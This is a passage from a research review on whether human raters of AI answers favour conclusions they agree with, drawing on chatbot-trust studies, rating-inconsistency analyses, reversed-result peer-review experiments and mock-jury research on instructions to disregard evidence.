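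Sharing a chatbot's politics barely affected what participants learned from it. When a chatbot correctly confirmed a true headline, trust rose by an average of 0.93 on a five-point scale. The rise was larger when the chatbot shared the participant's politics, but the researchers call the difference negligible. For false headlines, a political match made no detectable difference. The clearest exception was for true headlines far from the participant's own politics, where a chatbot that also seemed politically distant raised trust less than a more moderate one.

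This is encouraging evidence that people will learn from a source on the other political side. It is weaker evidence about how agreeing or disagreeing with a conclusion affects them, because both chatbots labelled at least 80% of headlines correctly and so usually reached the same verdict. Participants also rated the headlines, not the quality of the chatbots' answers. In a second study, 293 people could choose their chatbot, and 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one while 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. People may prefer a source from their own side even when the source's politics have little effect on what they come to believe.

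Other experiments found larger effects of political match. *How do people react to political bias in generative Artificial Intelligence?* reports three experiments with 513 participants, who were more willing to accept and rely on AI when they thought the bias in its text and images matched their own politics. As with Hall's results, this is a perceived match, and people may have thought the content was closer to their views because they liked it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,144 people in which the strongest warning about a chatbot's political bias made the chatbot 28% less persuasive. Raters who don't know which model wrote an answer, like the people in Westwood's study, are less exposed to this kind of influence.

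*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers prompted people to hold different beliefs about what an AI agent could do, and this changed their preferences between examples of its behaviour. It can be sensible to consider an agent's abilities when judging what it did, but the result shows that a preference label can depend on something the rater believed before looking at the options.

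### Annotators told to judge only the text

A Polish study comes closest to testing an instruction to leave oneself out of a judgement, although it did not involve chatbots. In *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models*, Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024) examined a model they had built to estimate how positive or negative a text is. Twenty psychology students labelled its training data, 10,000 Polish social media texts about politics, with five students rating each text. They were asked to rate the emotion they read in the text rather than the emotion they felt on reading it.

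The researchers then gave the model only the names of well-known politicians. A name expresses no emotion, so the scores should not have depended on party. But after the researchers adjusted for gender, politicians from Civic Coalition, the main centrist opposition group, scored nearly 6 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100 than those from the governing United Right. Party alone accounted for about half of the variation between names. Public trust in the politicians, measured by polls, did not explain the pattern.

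To find where the bias came from, the researchers removed the 459 training texts that mentioned these politicians (less than 6% of the total) and retrained the model. The gap fell from 5.8 points to 1.6. Their explanation is that students gave slightly more negative labels to texts about politicians they disliked, and that the model, trained on similar texts with different labels, learned to associate the difference with the politician's name.

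However, removing a text removes both its wording and its label, so this test can't show which was responsible. Texts that mention the government may be angrier, for example. The researchers reject that possibility because the average label on the texts mentioning a politician did not predict the model's score for the politician's name. But biased labels should also have lowered those averages, so the result is evidence against the researchers' own explanation too, unless the averages were too noisy to show anything. They may have been, since half of the politicians appeared in fewer than nine texts.

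The link to the students' own politics is weaker still. Five months later, 15 of the 20 answered a two-item questionnaire, but it was anonymous, so nobody could match a student's politics to that student's labels. All 15 supported the freedom of gay people to live as they wish, and they were divided on whether the government should reduce income differences. The model rated politicians from the far-right Confederation about as highly as Civic Coalition's, which would be surprising if progressive views had shaped the labels. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that the students may have been more hostile to the government than left-wing.

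Every student was told to judge the text, so the study cannot show whether that instruction reduced the bias. At most, it suggests that such an instruction did not remove the bias. The students also had a narrower task than someone rating an AI answer, since they had to report a text's emotion but not decide whether its argument was good.

### How stable the ratings are

All these studies assume that a rating expresses a view the rater really holds. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They searched two existing datasets for cases in which the same person had rated nearly identical material more than once, and counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

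In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI answers, 136 of 683 such pairs were inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which the prompt and answer were identical both times. One person had rated the reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to people having no real opinion, and 14 to people forming one on the spot from whatever came to mind. For answers that involved values, the second explanation was more common than the first. They chose only inconsistent cases, so these proportions don't apply to ratings in general.

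In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Of 673 pairs of ratings of similar prompts, 240 differed by at least 15 points, although some of those prompts differed in meaning and deserved different scores. When two prompts meant the same thing, people still rated them more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person rated the harm of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

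These errors did not cancel out. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the other half, and excluding highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a reward model trained on the remaining labels would be better.

They also found that raters' ideology, demographics, and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency. Ideology could still have had a substantial effect on the ratings, because a rater who adds ten points to every answer they agree with is consistent. Repeating questions can expose raters who are careless or have no opinion, but it cannot detect a rater's steady preference for answers they agree with. Keeping only the most consistent raters might even leave a developer with a larger share who have firm political convictions.

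Collecting more labels tends to average out random differences between ratings, but it does not remove a tendency, shared by most raters, to favor answers they agree with.

### The experiment these studies leave undone

None of the studies described here is a reversed-conclusion experiment on AI raters, so none can measure β. Westwood and his colleagues recorded people's politics and asked them about the quality of the answers, but those answers differed in many ways besides slant. Naveed and Fain used random assignment, but they changed the chatbot's manner along with its opinions.

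The missing experiment does not need to be large. If β is half a standard deviation, the average that Ditto and colleagues found, about 130 people would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. This assumes that each person rates one answer and that the sample is split evenly between the two sides of an issue. If β is closer to the average in the unpublished experiments, the experiment would need about 400 people, still far fewer than the 10,007 who judged slant in 2025.

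Researchers have run experiments of this kind on other people whose job is to judge quality, including scientists who review manuscripts. Like AI raters, reviewers are supposed to apply set criteria whatever the conclusion. They usually know far more about the subject than a crowd worker does and spend longer on each piece, which should make it easier to judge the method. But they may also have built a career on one side of the question.

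## Peer review of manuscripts with reversed results

Journal editors usually ask a few researchers, called referees or reviewers, to rate a submitted manuscript and recommend whether to publish it. Since the 1970s, a few researchers have sent referees versions of the same manuscript with opposite results.

### Five versions of one manuscript

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, chose a question that divided psychologists at the time, whether rewarding a child for an activity makes the child lose interest in it once the rewards stop. Critics of such rewards thought so, and warned that rewarding schoolwork could make children value it less. Nearly all behaviourists, who study how rewards and punishments shape behaviour, denied this.

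Mahoney picked 75 referees from the guest reviewers of a journal that energetically promoted behaviourist methods. He asked them to review a short article, supposedly for a forthcoming book, using the journal's criteria. He had invented the experiment it described. In it, one group of preschool children won toys for solving puzzles, another could play with the puzzles but won nothing, and a control group had no access to the puzzles. After a six-week break, all the children could play with the puzzles, and nobody won toys.

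Mahoney randomly assigned 15 referees to each of five versions of a manuscript, all with the same introduction and method. In the version with welcome results, the children who had won toys stayed more interested than those who had only played. For the unwelcome version, he swapped the labels and data of those two groups, so both versions reported an equally clear effect. Another version had no results. The last two had ambiguous results, and the discussion concluded that rewards did no harm in one version and that they did in the other.

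Referees rated each part of the article as poor, marginal, adequate or good, which Mahoney scored as 0, 2, 4 or 6. He scored their recommendations on the same scale, from 0 for rejection to 6 for acceptance without changes. He received 67 reviews. The table gives the average scores, with group sizes calculated from his percentages.

| | Welcome results | Unwelcome results | No results | Ambiguous, welcome discussion | Ambiguous, unwelcome discussion |
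|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referees | 12 | 14 | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| Relevance of topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Method | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Presentation of data | 4.3 | 2.6 | – | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Recommendation | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

Referees rated the same method a little better than "adequate" when it led to welcome results and a little better than "marginal" when it led to unwelcome ones. One referee called the version with welcome results "a very fine study", while a referee of the other version found "so many problems with this paper" that it was hard to know where to begin.

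Referees who saw no results recommended the article about as warmly as those who saw welcome results. The gap in recommendations therefore seems to come mostly from referees marking the article down for unwelcome results rather than up for welcome ones. But the referees who saw no results may have been generous, since some of them wrote that they assumed the missing parts would be sound.

The two ambiguous versions are closer to a pair of AI answers that report the same facts and draw opposite conclusions. The slant of the discussion made no detectable difference to their scores, though the version with the unwelcome discussion scored slightly higher. Referees might object more to unwelcome data than to unwelcome opinions, but they rated both versions so low that the scores had little room to differ.

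Referees also failed to keep their ratings of the parts separate. Among those who saw clear results, ratings of the method correlated at .94 with the final recommendation (1 is a perfect correlation). Mahoney suggested a halo effect, in which a favourable or unfavourable impression of one part spreads to the others. If so, raters asked to score an AI answer's accuracy and reasoning separately may give scores that both reflect one overall impression.

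### The mistake that referees noticed selectively

Mahoney's manuscript contained an unintended mistake. It said that the researchers had divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible, and the tables of results listed 12 children. A quarter of the referees who saw welcome results pointed this out, compared with 71% of those who saw unwelcome results. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026), a review of randomised experiments on peer review, describes the mistake as deliberate, but Mahoney called it a typographical error he had overlooked.

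This suggests that agreement affects how hard people look for faults as well as how heavily they weigh them. A referee who dislikes the result has more reason to check the arithmetic than one who likes it. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) ran two experiments on everyday arguments and found that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and then judged them weaker.

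Selective scrutiny is difficult to detect from a rater's reasons, because the faults the rater finds can be real. Suppose two AI answers about the death penalty each contain one factual mistake, and a rater notices mistakes at the rates in Mahoney's experiment. The rater will notice only the mistake in the answer they disagree with about 54% of the time, and only the mistake in the answer they agree with about 7% of the time. If they choose whichever answer seems free of mistakes, they will usually favour their own side, and a supervisor who checks their reason will find it correct.

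Among Mahoney's referees who saw ambiguous results, 7 of 13 noticed the mistake when the discussion suited behaviourists, but only 4 of 14 did when it didn't. Selective scrutiny would predict the opposite, although a difference this small could be chance. Mahoney could also count only the mistakes that referees mentioned, a limitation Boudreau points out in discussing a later experiment with planted errors. A referee who has decided to recommend an article may notice a mistake and not report it.

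A larger experiment found a much smaller effect. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, used a data test for applicants to research jobs at the World Bank. Applicants first read about six trials of a type of teaching programme, all with positive effects, and most predicted a similar effect in a new trial. They then analysed the new trial's data, in which 99 stood for a missing test score. Anyone who treated the 99s as real scores would find either a clear benefit, as expected, or clear harm, although the correct answer was close to zero. Each applicant analysed data from two states in random order, one that gave the false benefit and one that gave the false harm.

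Among the 788 applicants in the main analysis, only 7.8% of those whose first result was the expected one caught the mistake at that point. An unexpected result raised the chance of catching it by about 1.4 percentage points, or almost a fifth. The evidence is borderline, since chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 5% of the time. The estimate Ferman and Finamor had originally planned, which used only the first question, was smaller and too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

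Some of the difference between the experiments may be because these applicants had formed their expectation a few minutes earlier, while many of Mahoney's referees had probably defended theirs for years. Better programmers caught the mistake more often overall, but there was no sign that the expected result misled them less.

### What 67 reviews can show

Mahoney's groups were very small. The 1.8-point gap in ratings of the method is compatible with a true effect from just above zero to about 3.5 points, calculated from the test statistic he reported. (The ranges printed in his paper centre on the test statistics instead of the differences, apparently by mistake.) Only 3 of 12 referees in one group mentioned the overlooked error, compared with 10 of 14 in the other. If one more of the 12 had mentioned it, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant.

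Boudreau adds that random assignment doesn't reliably balance groups of this size. One group may have contained more lenient referees or more specialists, and Mahoney didn't publish a comparison of the groups' backgrounds. Boudreau therefore treats the study as proof that results can change referees' judgements, but not as a measurement of how much.

Mahoney also inferred the referees' beliefs from the journal they reviewed for. As Boudreau points out, some may have found the contrary result more appealing. One referee, whose copy of the manuscript included no results, wrote that the only results worth publishing would show a decline among the rewarded children. But wrong guesses about beliefs tend to hide an agreement effect rather than create one. If a tenth of the referees held the opposite view and were equally biased, the average gap would be 80% of the true β.

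Mahoney recruited only supporters of behaviourism, so he could not use critics to check whether the two versions were equally good. The gap he measured is β plus any difference in quality, d. Swapping the labels should have kept d small, but referees who knew the earlier research could reasonably have found one result less plausible. The Bayesian defence of prior beliefs applies in that case.

Mahoney's referees also disagreed with one another far more than they realised. Afterwards, he asked them to predict how closely their ratings would match other referees', on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none beyond chance. They predicted .69 for the method, but the actual figure was .03. They predicted .72 for the final recommendation, but the actual figure was .30. People who overestimate so greatly how much others agree with them may not be able to tell when a belief has influenced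 their judgement.

Training referees to agree would not necessarily help. Mahoney warned that they could reach perfect agreement "by simply sharing the same ideological or methodological biases".

### Activists, telepathy and refugees

Abramowitz and colleagues (1975) published a controlled experiment on journal review two years before Mahoney published his, which he thought was the first. They sent psychologists a short report comparing the psychological well-being of student political activists with that of other students. In one version, they swapped every mention of activists and non-activists in the results and discussion, which reversed the findings. The referees differed in how liberal they were and in whether they specialized in the area. All thought they were helping to test a new rating form.

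Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, summarise the study by Abramowitz and colleagues as showing that left-leaning psychologists gave higher ratings to the manuscript in which activists were better off. The original finding was more qualified. Referees' politics sometimes influenced whether they thought the manuscript deserved publication, but had little detectable effect on their ratings of specific scientific criteria. The difference between overall and specific ratings matters for AI training because a rater who picks the better of two answers is giving an overall verdict, like a referee judging whether a manuscript should be published.

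This experiment does not settle whether specific criteria protect people from the effect. Referees may have judged the manuscript fairly on those criteria and then let their politics affect the verdict, or the study may have been too small to detect a modest effect on each criterion. In Mahoney's experiment, the rating for method changed as much as the recommendation did.

In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Koehler (1993) also compared broad and specific judgements. He first tested 297 graduate students in the sciences, who gave higher ratings to research reports that agreed with their beliefs. The effect was larger among students with stronger beliefs, and larger for broad judgements, such as the overall quality of the method, than for specific ones, such as whether the random assignment was adequate.

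Koehler then studied scientists on opposite sides of a long-standing dispute. According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post about the paper, he sent one invented study each to 195 parapsychologists, who study claims such as telepathy, and 131 people from sceptics' organisations. The studies used the ganzfeld method, in which a "receiver" tries to identify what a "sender" elsewhere is looking at. Some of the studies supported telepathy and others did not. Koehler also varied their quality, for example by changing how well the researchers had separated the sender from the receiver. About 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the sceptics replied.

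Both groups gave higher ratings to studies that supported their beliefs. The effect was somewhat larger among the sceptics, but the difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance. Sceptics might defend their ratings by appealing to their prior beliefs, because telepathy would conflict with much of established science. But prior beliefs can't justify both groups' ratings equally, since the groups can't both be right to be so confident.

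The written comments were less consistent with the ratings. Most were negative regardless of the study's quality. Sceptics, whose ratings depended somewhat more on agreement, were less critical of good studies than bad ones, while parapsychologists criticised both about equally. A company that tests whether raters can recognise good work on questions without political content may therefore learn little about the size of each rater's β.

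In the most recent of these experiments, *Ideological biases in research evaluations?*, Finseraas, Midtbøen and Thorbjørnsrud (2022) asked Norwegian social scientists to evaluate an invented trial of meetings between ethnic Norwegians and newly arrived refugees. Participants' attitudes became more liberal after the meetings in one version, which supports the theory that contact between groups reduces prejudice, and less liberal in the other, as expected if contact produces conflict. The research design was identical, but researchers rated its quality and relevance higher when the result supported the contact theory.

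Most Norwegian social scientists would probably welcome that result. According to Finseraas's slides on ideological bias in research, *Ideologiske skjevheter i (trygde)forskningen?*, 82% of the country's social scientists support one of four left-wing or green parties, compared with 44% of the electorate. Only 17% disagree that immigration policy should be more liberal, compared with 47% of the population.

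The researchers also evaluated an invented study of robots in care for the elderly. Its conclusion varied too, but this made no difference to their ratings, which suggests that researchers don't simply give lower marks to certain kinds of conclusion whatever the topic. The comparison is imperfect because the robot study was qualitative and the refugee study was a randomised trial. Researchers may also have had firmer expectations about contact with refugees than about robots, so the difference could come from prior knowledge as well as politics. Finseraas interprets the difference as the use of irrelevant information to judge quality, but this assumes that such information is irrelevant, which is disputed.

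### A preference for positive results

Referees may also favour some results for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), describes an experiment by Emerson and colleagues (2010) at two orthopaedic journals. Each reviewer received one of two versions of a clinical trial that the researchers had made up, one reporting a difference between the treatments and the other reporting none. In all, 210 reviewers returned reports.

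Of the reviewers who saw the positive version, 97.3% recommended publication, compared with 80.0% of those who saw the no-difference version. The first group gave the method an average score of 8.24 and the second gave it 7.53, although the method sections were identical. Emerson and colleagues had also planted errors in both versions, and reviewers found an average of 0.41 in the positive version and 0.85 in the no-difference version. So reviewers can be selective in their scrutiny even when a study isn't meant to challenge anyone's side, and a disappointing result may be enough to make them look harder.

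Economists show a similar preference. In *The Null Result Penalty* (2023), from the Norwegian School of Economics, they judged studies without a clear effect to be lower in quality, less important and less publishable than otherwise identical studies with one. They also thought the estimates were less precise, although the precision was the same. The penalty was about as large among journal editors as among doctoral students, so experience did not seem to reduce it.

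A preference for positive results that people on both sides share counts towards d and not β, because it raises everyone's ratings of the same version. It also can't explain the four experiments on beliefs. Mahoney's two main versions both reported a clear effect. Abramowitz and colleagues only swapped which students were better off, and in the Norwegian trial, attitudes changed in one direction or the other. Koehler's sceptics preferred studies that found no telepathy, which is the opposite of a preference for positive results.

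The closest equivalent in AI rating might be a preference for answers that reach a definite conclusion. But the Americans in Hall's survey rated answers without a slant highest, so AI raters may not share referees' preferences.

It is less clear how much a preference for positive results affects what journals publish. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed manuscripts submitted for publication and found that those with positive results were 36% more likely to be published than those with negative results. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data were compatible with anything from no difference to an advantage of 88%. These were real manuscripts that differed in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the result as Emerson's experiment does. But an editor who reads several reports may also correct some individual reviewers' mistakes.

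### Beliefs in producing research

Borjas and Breznau's own research is about how people produce results, not how they judge them. They analysed an earlier project in which 71 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes, producing 1,253 estimates. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find more positive effects than teams that opposed it, though only nine teams were opposed. The difference came mainly from the choices teams made in their analysis.

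Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, attribute the result to a coding error that effectively left out 80 data points from four teams. Correcting the error made the link to ideology statistically insignificant. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post on the dispute, explains that each of these teams was the only one in its category of academic disciplines, so the analysis had no similar team to compare it with. Auspurg and Brüderl also tried 81 reasonable alternatives to the original analysis, and none showed a clear link.

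In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply that the claim of a coding error is "simply false" and stand by their conclusions. Even if there was no error, the finding is weak evidence because it depends on how the analysis classifies four teams. It is also of little use for understanding raters, who choose between answers a model has already written.

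### How large the effect is among experts

The four experiments on beliefs complement one another, because each has a weakness that at least one of the others avoids.

| Experiment | Evaluators | Recruited opposing sides? | Effect on broad judgements | Effect on specific ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student activists, 1975 | Psychologists | Yes, more and less liberal | Sometimes | Largely none |
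| Rewards for children, 1977 | Behaviourist referees | No | 1.4 points out of 6 on the recommendation | 1.8 points out of 6 on the method |
| Telepathy, 1993 | Parapsychologists and sceptics | Yes | Yes | Smaller than for broad judgements |
| Contact with refugees, 2022 | Norwegian social scientists | No, mostly left-leaning | Yes, on quality and relevance | Not tested separately |

All four experiments found that experts favoured conclusions they agreed with, on topics as different as puzzles and telepathy. Mahoney's result is therefore unlikely to be due only to chance in how reviewers were assigned. But four experiments are not many, and journals may be less willing to publish one that finds no bias, which is also a possible problem with the partisan-bias experiments.

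The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Mahoney's gaps, apart from the one for topic relevance, are between 0.8 and 1.1 standard deviations, about twice the average that Ditto and colleagues found among Americans in general. His estimates are so imprecise, though, that the true effect among his referees could have been no larger than that average. The four experiments show that expertise is not enough to remove the effect, but they can't show whether experts are more or less biased than crowd workers, because none of them tested laypeople on the same manuscript.

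Doctors or economists hired to rate AI answers should catch more mistakes than non-experts, but they may look harder for mistakes in answers they disagree with. The two experiments that compared broad and specific judgements suggest that this bias is smaller when experts answer a narrow question, such as whether the random assignment was adequate. Mahoney's rating for method was broader, which may be why it changed so much when the results were reversed.

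Boudreau concludes from 52 published studies that peer review is more reliable at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work. This could also increase the effect of raters' beliefs when they judge AI answers, because they often have to choose between two competent ones. Even a slight preference for the answer they agree with can then decide the label.

Mahoney proposed that referees judge a study's relevance and method before they see its results. A journal can do that because the method makes sense without the results, but an argument for abolishing the death penalty can't be separated so easily from its conclusion. Raters will usually know which side an answer takes and will have to disregard that. Mahoney gave his referees criteria but did not tell them to ignore whether they liked the results. Courts do instruct jurors to disregard things they have already heard.

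## Jurors, judges and instructions to disregard

Jurors sometimes hear information that the law does not allow them to use. A witness might mention that the defendant has been to prison before, and the judge will then tell the jury to disregard it. Even if the information is true and makes the defendant look guilty, jurors must try to reach the verdict they would have reached without it. Google asks for something similar when it forbids the people who rate its search results from using their political views.

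Sklansky (2013) distinguishes an instruction to disregard from a limiting instruction, which allows jurors to use evidence for one purpose only. For example, jurors may use a past conviction to doubt the defendant's honesty as a witness, but not to infer that he committed this crime. Raters face a similar task when they score an answer on separate criteria. A rater's knowledge of deterrence should affect the score for accuracy but not the score for clarity.

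American courts presume that jurors follow these instructions. *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*, an essay for trial lawyers, traces the presumption to an 1880 Supreme Court case, decided long before anyone had tested it. In 1949 Justice Robert Jackson wrote that all practising lawyers knew the presumption to be "unmitigated fiction".

Psychologists have since run many experiments with mock jurors, people who read or watch a case and give a verdict as if they were on the jury. The researcher randomly chooses who hears the evidence that jurors are told to disregard. If those people disregard it completely, their verdicts should match, on average, the verdicts of people who never heard it. Researchers can't run the same test on a rater's view of the death penalty, because they can't randomly assign a belief that someone has held for years. But mock jurors have known the forbidden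 fact for only a few minutes, so it should be easier to set aside than a long-held belief.

### How much an instruction removes

Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence moved verdicts in the direction it pointed, even after a judge told jurors to ignore it. Steblay and colleagues described the remaining effect as small but "quite robust". For evidence against the defendant, the instruction worked less well if the judge gave no reason or said the evidence came from an illegal search or recording. Other reasons may improve compliance. Evidence seemed to gain weight when a lawyer objected to it and the judge allowed it.

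An experiment by Kassin and Sommers (1997) shows how much the reason for disregarding evidence can matter. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) describe it in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* College students read about a man accused of murdering his estranged wife and a male neighbour. The case against him was weak, but some students also learned of a recorded phone call in which he incriminated himself.

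| What the students learned | Voted guilty |
|---|---|
| No recording | 24% |
| Recording, which the judge allowed | 79% |
| Recording, excluded because there was no warrant for it | 55% |
| Recording, excluded because it was inaudible | 24% |

The recording raised the conviction rate by 55 percentage points when students could use it. It still raised the rate by 31 points when it was excluded for lack of a warrant, but not at all when it was excluded as inaudible.

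That last result is weak evidence about jurors' self-control. Jurors have no reason to rely on a tape once they learn that nobody can make out the words, so they have nothing left to disregard. If they learn instead that the police had no warrant, they still have good reason to think the defendant guilty and must leave that reason out of their verdict. A rater who opposes the death penalty is in much the same position when guidelines forbid political opinions, because nobody has given the rater any reason to doubt that opinion.

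A developer could give raters a better reason than "those are the rules". It could explain that it wants labels to reflect what raters find in an answer, and that adding their prior beliefs could count those beliefs more than once. But this explanation wouldn't make the beliefs seem unreliable, as poor audio did for the inaudible tape. And in a 1995 experiment by Pickel, a purely legal explanation did not help mock jurors disregard evidence.

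Results also differ widely between experiments. In an early University of Chicago experiment, 30 mock juries considered the case of a woman injured in a car crash. They awarded her an average of $33,000 if they learned that the other driver was uninsured, $37,000 if they learned that the driver was insured, and $46,000 if the judge then told them to disregard the insurance. With so few juries this could be chance, but Wistrich and colleagues list several later experiments in which an instruction backfired. In others it had no effect, worked partly or worked completely. The type of evidence may explain some of the variation. Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009) report that mock jurors ignored inadmissible evidence if it was unremarkable, but not if it was unusual.

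### Why people keep using what they should disregard

Some jurors may not want to disregard evidence. A person who is sure that the defendant is a murderer may think it wrong to acquit him because the police had no warrant, and people tend to resist being told what to think. A rater who finds executions barbaric could be similarly reluctant to give a high mark to a skilful defence of them.

Even jurors who want to comply may find it hard to stop thinking about evidence they were told to disregard. In a well-known experiment that Wistrich and colleagues describe, researchers told students not to think of a white bear, and the students reported thinking of one more than once a minute. People who are trying to avoid a thought have to remember what it is in order to check that they aren't having it.

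Even someone who puts a fact out of mind may already have drawn conclusions from it. Golding and Hauselt (1994) had some students hear an unpleasant remark about a teaching assistant, and later asked all the students to rate how nice she was from one to ten. Students who had not heard the remark gave her 9.33, and those who had heard it gave her 6.58. When the speaker added that she probably shouldn't have made the remark, the rating was 6.71. When she added instead that she had been thinking of someone else, the rating was 8.09, so this correction reversed only a little over half of the remark's effect.

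Probably the most serious difficulty for raters is that their beliefs have already shaped how they judge evidence. A belief about the death penalty, for example, has had years to influence which facts a person finds significant and which arguments seem strong. A rater who sets the belief aside while rating will still judge the answer by those standards.

### What deliberation changes

Jurors discuss a case before they decide, while most mock jurors and AI raters judge alone. Discussion might help, since one juror can remind the others what the judge said. But acting as a group did not prevent the $46,000 average in Chicago, which came from whole juries.

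Discussion can also introduce errors. *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory* describes an experiment in which a judge's instruction about misinformation had no effect on mock jurors' memory errors or decisions. Only 6.5% of the jurors mentioned the instruction when summarising the judge's instructions in their own words, and 25% did not remember it when researchers asked them directly. A rater who has read a long set of guidelines could easily overlook or forget one sentence about personal opinions.

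Discussion among raters has not been shown to help them set aside their own beliefs, and whether it helps may depend on who is in the group. If all the raters oppose the death penalty, they probably won't notice that they gave an answer a high mark for opposing it.

### Four remedies tested together

In *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024) tested four additions to the judge's instruction. The case concerned a man who had shot someone in a bar fight and claimed self-defence, and the inadmissible evidence was an old conviction. In the first two additions, jurors either promised at the start to disregard any inadmissible evidence or gave advice to help future jurors do so. In the third, the judge explained why the evidence deserved little weight. In the fourth, the defence lawyer questioned the prosecution's motives for mentioning it, a method that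 had worked in earlier experiments.

In the first experiment, the researchers split 322 people into 16 groups of about 20, one for each possible combination of the four remedies. None of the remedies had a detectable effect by itself. The researchers tested 15 effects, one for each remedy and each possible interaction among them, and only the interaction of all four was statistically significant. If no remedy did anything, 15 independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 54% of the time. The interaction is also hard to interpret because it compares people who received none, two or four of the remedies with people who received one or three. It does not directly show that all four are better than none.

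The second experiment put 624 new people into four groups.

| What the mock jurors read | Voted guilty |
|---|---|
| No mention of the old conviction | 43.5% |
| Old conviction, with no objection | 44.7% |
| Old conviction and an instruction to disregard it | 46.5% |
| Old conviction, the instruction and all four remedies | 37.2% |

The old conviction barely affected verdicts, so there was almost no effect for an instruction to remove. People who received all four remedies convicted less often than those who received only the instruction. The difference was significant on a one-sided test, which looks only for a change in the predicted direction (p = 0.049), but not on the usual two-sided test (p = 0.098).

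People who received the remedies also convicted less often than people who had never heard of the conviction. If that gap is real, the remedies did something other than help jurors disregard the conviction. They may have biased jurors towards the defence, since one of them was a speech suggesting that the prosecution's case was weak. A remedy for raters could overcorrect in the same way. Raters anxious to seem fair might mark down answers they agree with, which would make β negative.

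Sandberg and colleagues suggest that the remedies could work better on real juries, which deliberate at length. Their participants spent an average of about eight minutes on the second experiment and decided alone, so they are a fairly good model of raters, though a poor one of juries.

### One video, two protests

Raters have to set aside their values as well as single outside facts, such as an old conviction. Jurors bring values to court too. In "They Saw a Protest" (2012), Kahan and his colleagues showed 200 American adults a video of a demonstration that the police had broken up. According to Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, the viewers acted as jurors in a lawsuit by the protesters. They had to decide whether the video supported the police, who said the protesters had threatened bystanders and blocked their way into a building, or the protesters, who said they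 had been peaceful.

Half the viewers were told that the protesters were opposing abortion outside a clinic. The other half were told that the protesters were students at a military recruitment centre, opposing the policy that barred openly gay people from the armed forces. The right to free speech covers both causes, so the cause should have made no difference.

Viewers' outlooks made a large difference to what they saw at a protest. Those with opposing outlooks disagreed about whether the protesters had blocked pedestrians, threatened them with signs or shouted in their faces, even when they thought they were watching the same protest. Viewers who shared an outlook also disagreed about these facts when they thought they were watching different protests.

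Those are narrow questions about visible events. Narrow questions seemed to reduce the agreement effect in the peer review experiments of Abramowitz and Koehler, but they did not remove it here. The results may differ because a crowded video leaves a lot to interpretation, while the method for assigning people to groups is written down in a manuscript.

### The water containers in the desert

Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, tested whether legal training protects people from this. They asked 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public to rule on the same two invented cases.

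One case concerned a law against "depositing" junk or other debris in a wildlife preserve. The defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border, and the government wanted to fine them. They replied that they had not thrown the containers away, because people would keep using them. Half the participants read that the defendants were construction workers, who would drink the water while building a border fence. The rest read that the defendants belonged to an aid group and had left the water for migrants crossing the border illegally. The law was ambiguous, but nothing in it depended on who the defendants were.

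The researchers measured participants' outlooks on two scales. One ran from hierarchical, for people who accept differences of rank and authority, to egalitarian. The other ran from individualist, for people who think everyone should look after themselves, to communitarian. The researchers expected hierarchical individualists to be harder on the aid group and egalitarian communitarians to be harder on the fence builders.

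Members of the public were on average 29 points more likely to find a violation when that ruling suited their outlook. Among hierarchical individualists, 77% ruled against the aid group and 41% against the builders, a gap of 36 points. Among egalitarian communitarians, the figures were 52% and 74%, a gap of −22 points. As in the death penalty studies, β is half the difference between the two gaps, which gives the 29 points.

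In the other case, a police officer leaked confidential information to a family-planning centre. Depending on the version of the case, the centre either gave out free information on birth control and abortion services or counselled women on alternatives to abortion. Participants had to decide whether the officer had to know that the leak was a crime to be guilty. The table gives the effect of outlook on rulings in percentage points, with 95% margins of error.

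| Group | Water containers | Leaked information | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 29 ± 9 | 16 ± 9 | 22 ± 6 |
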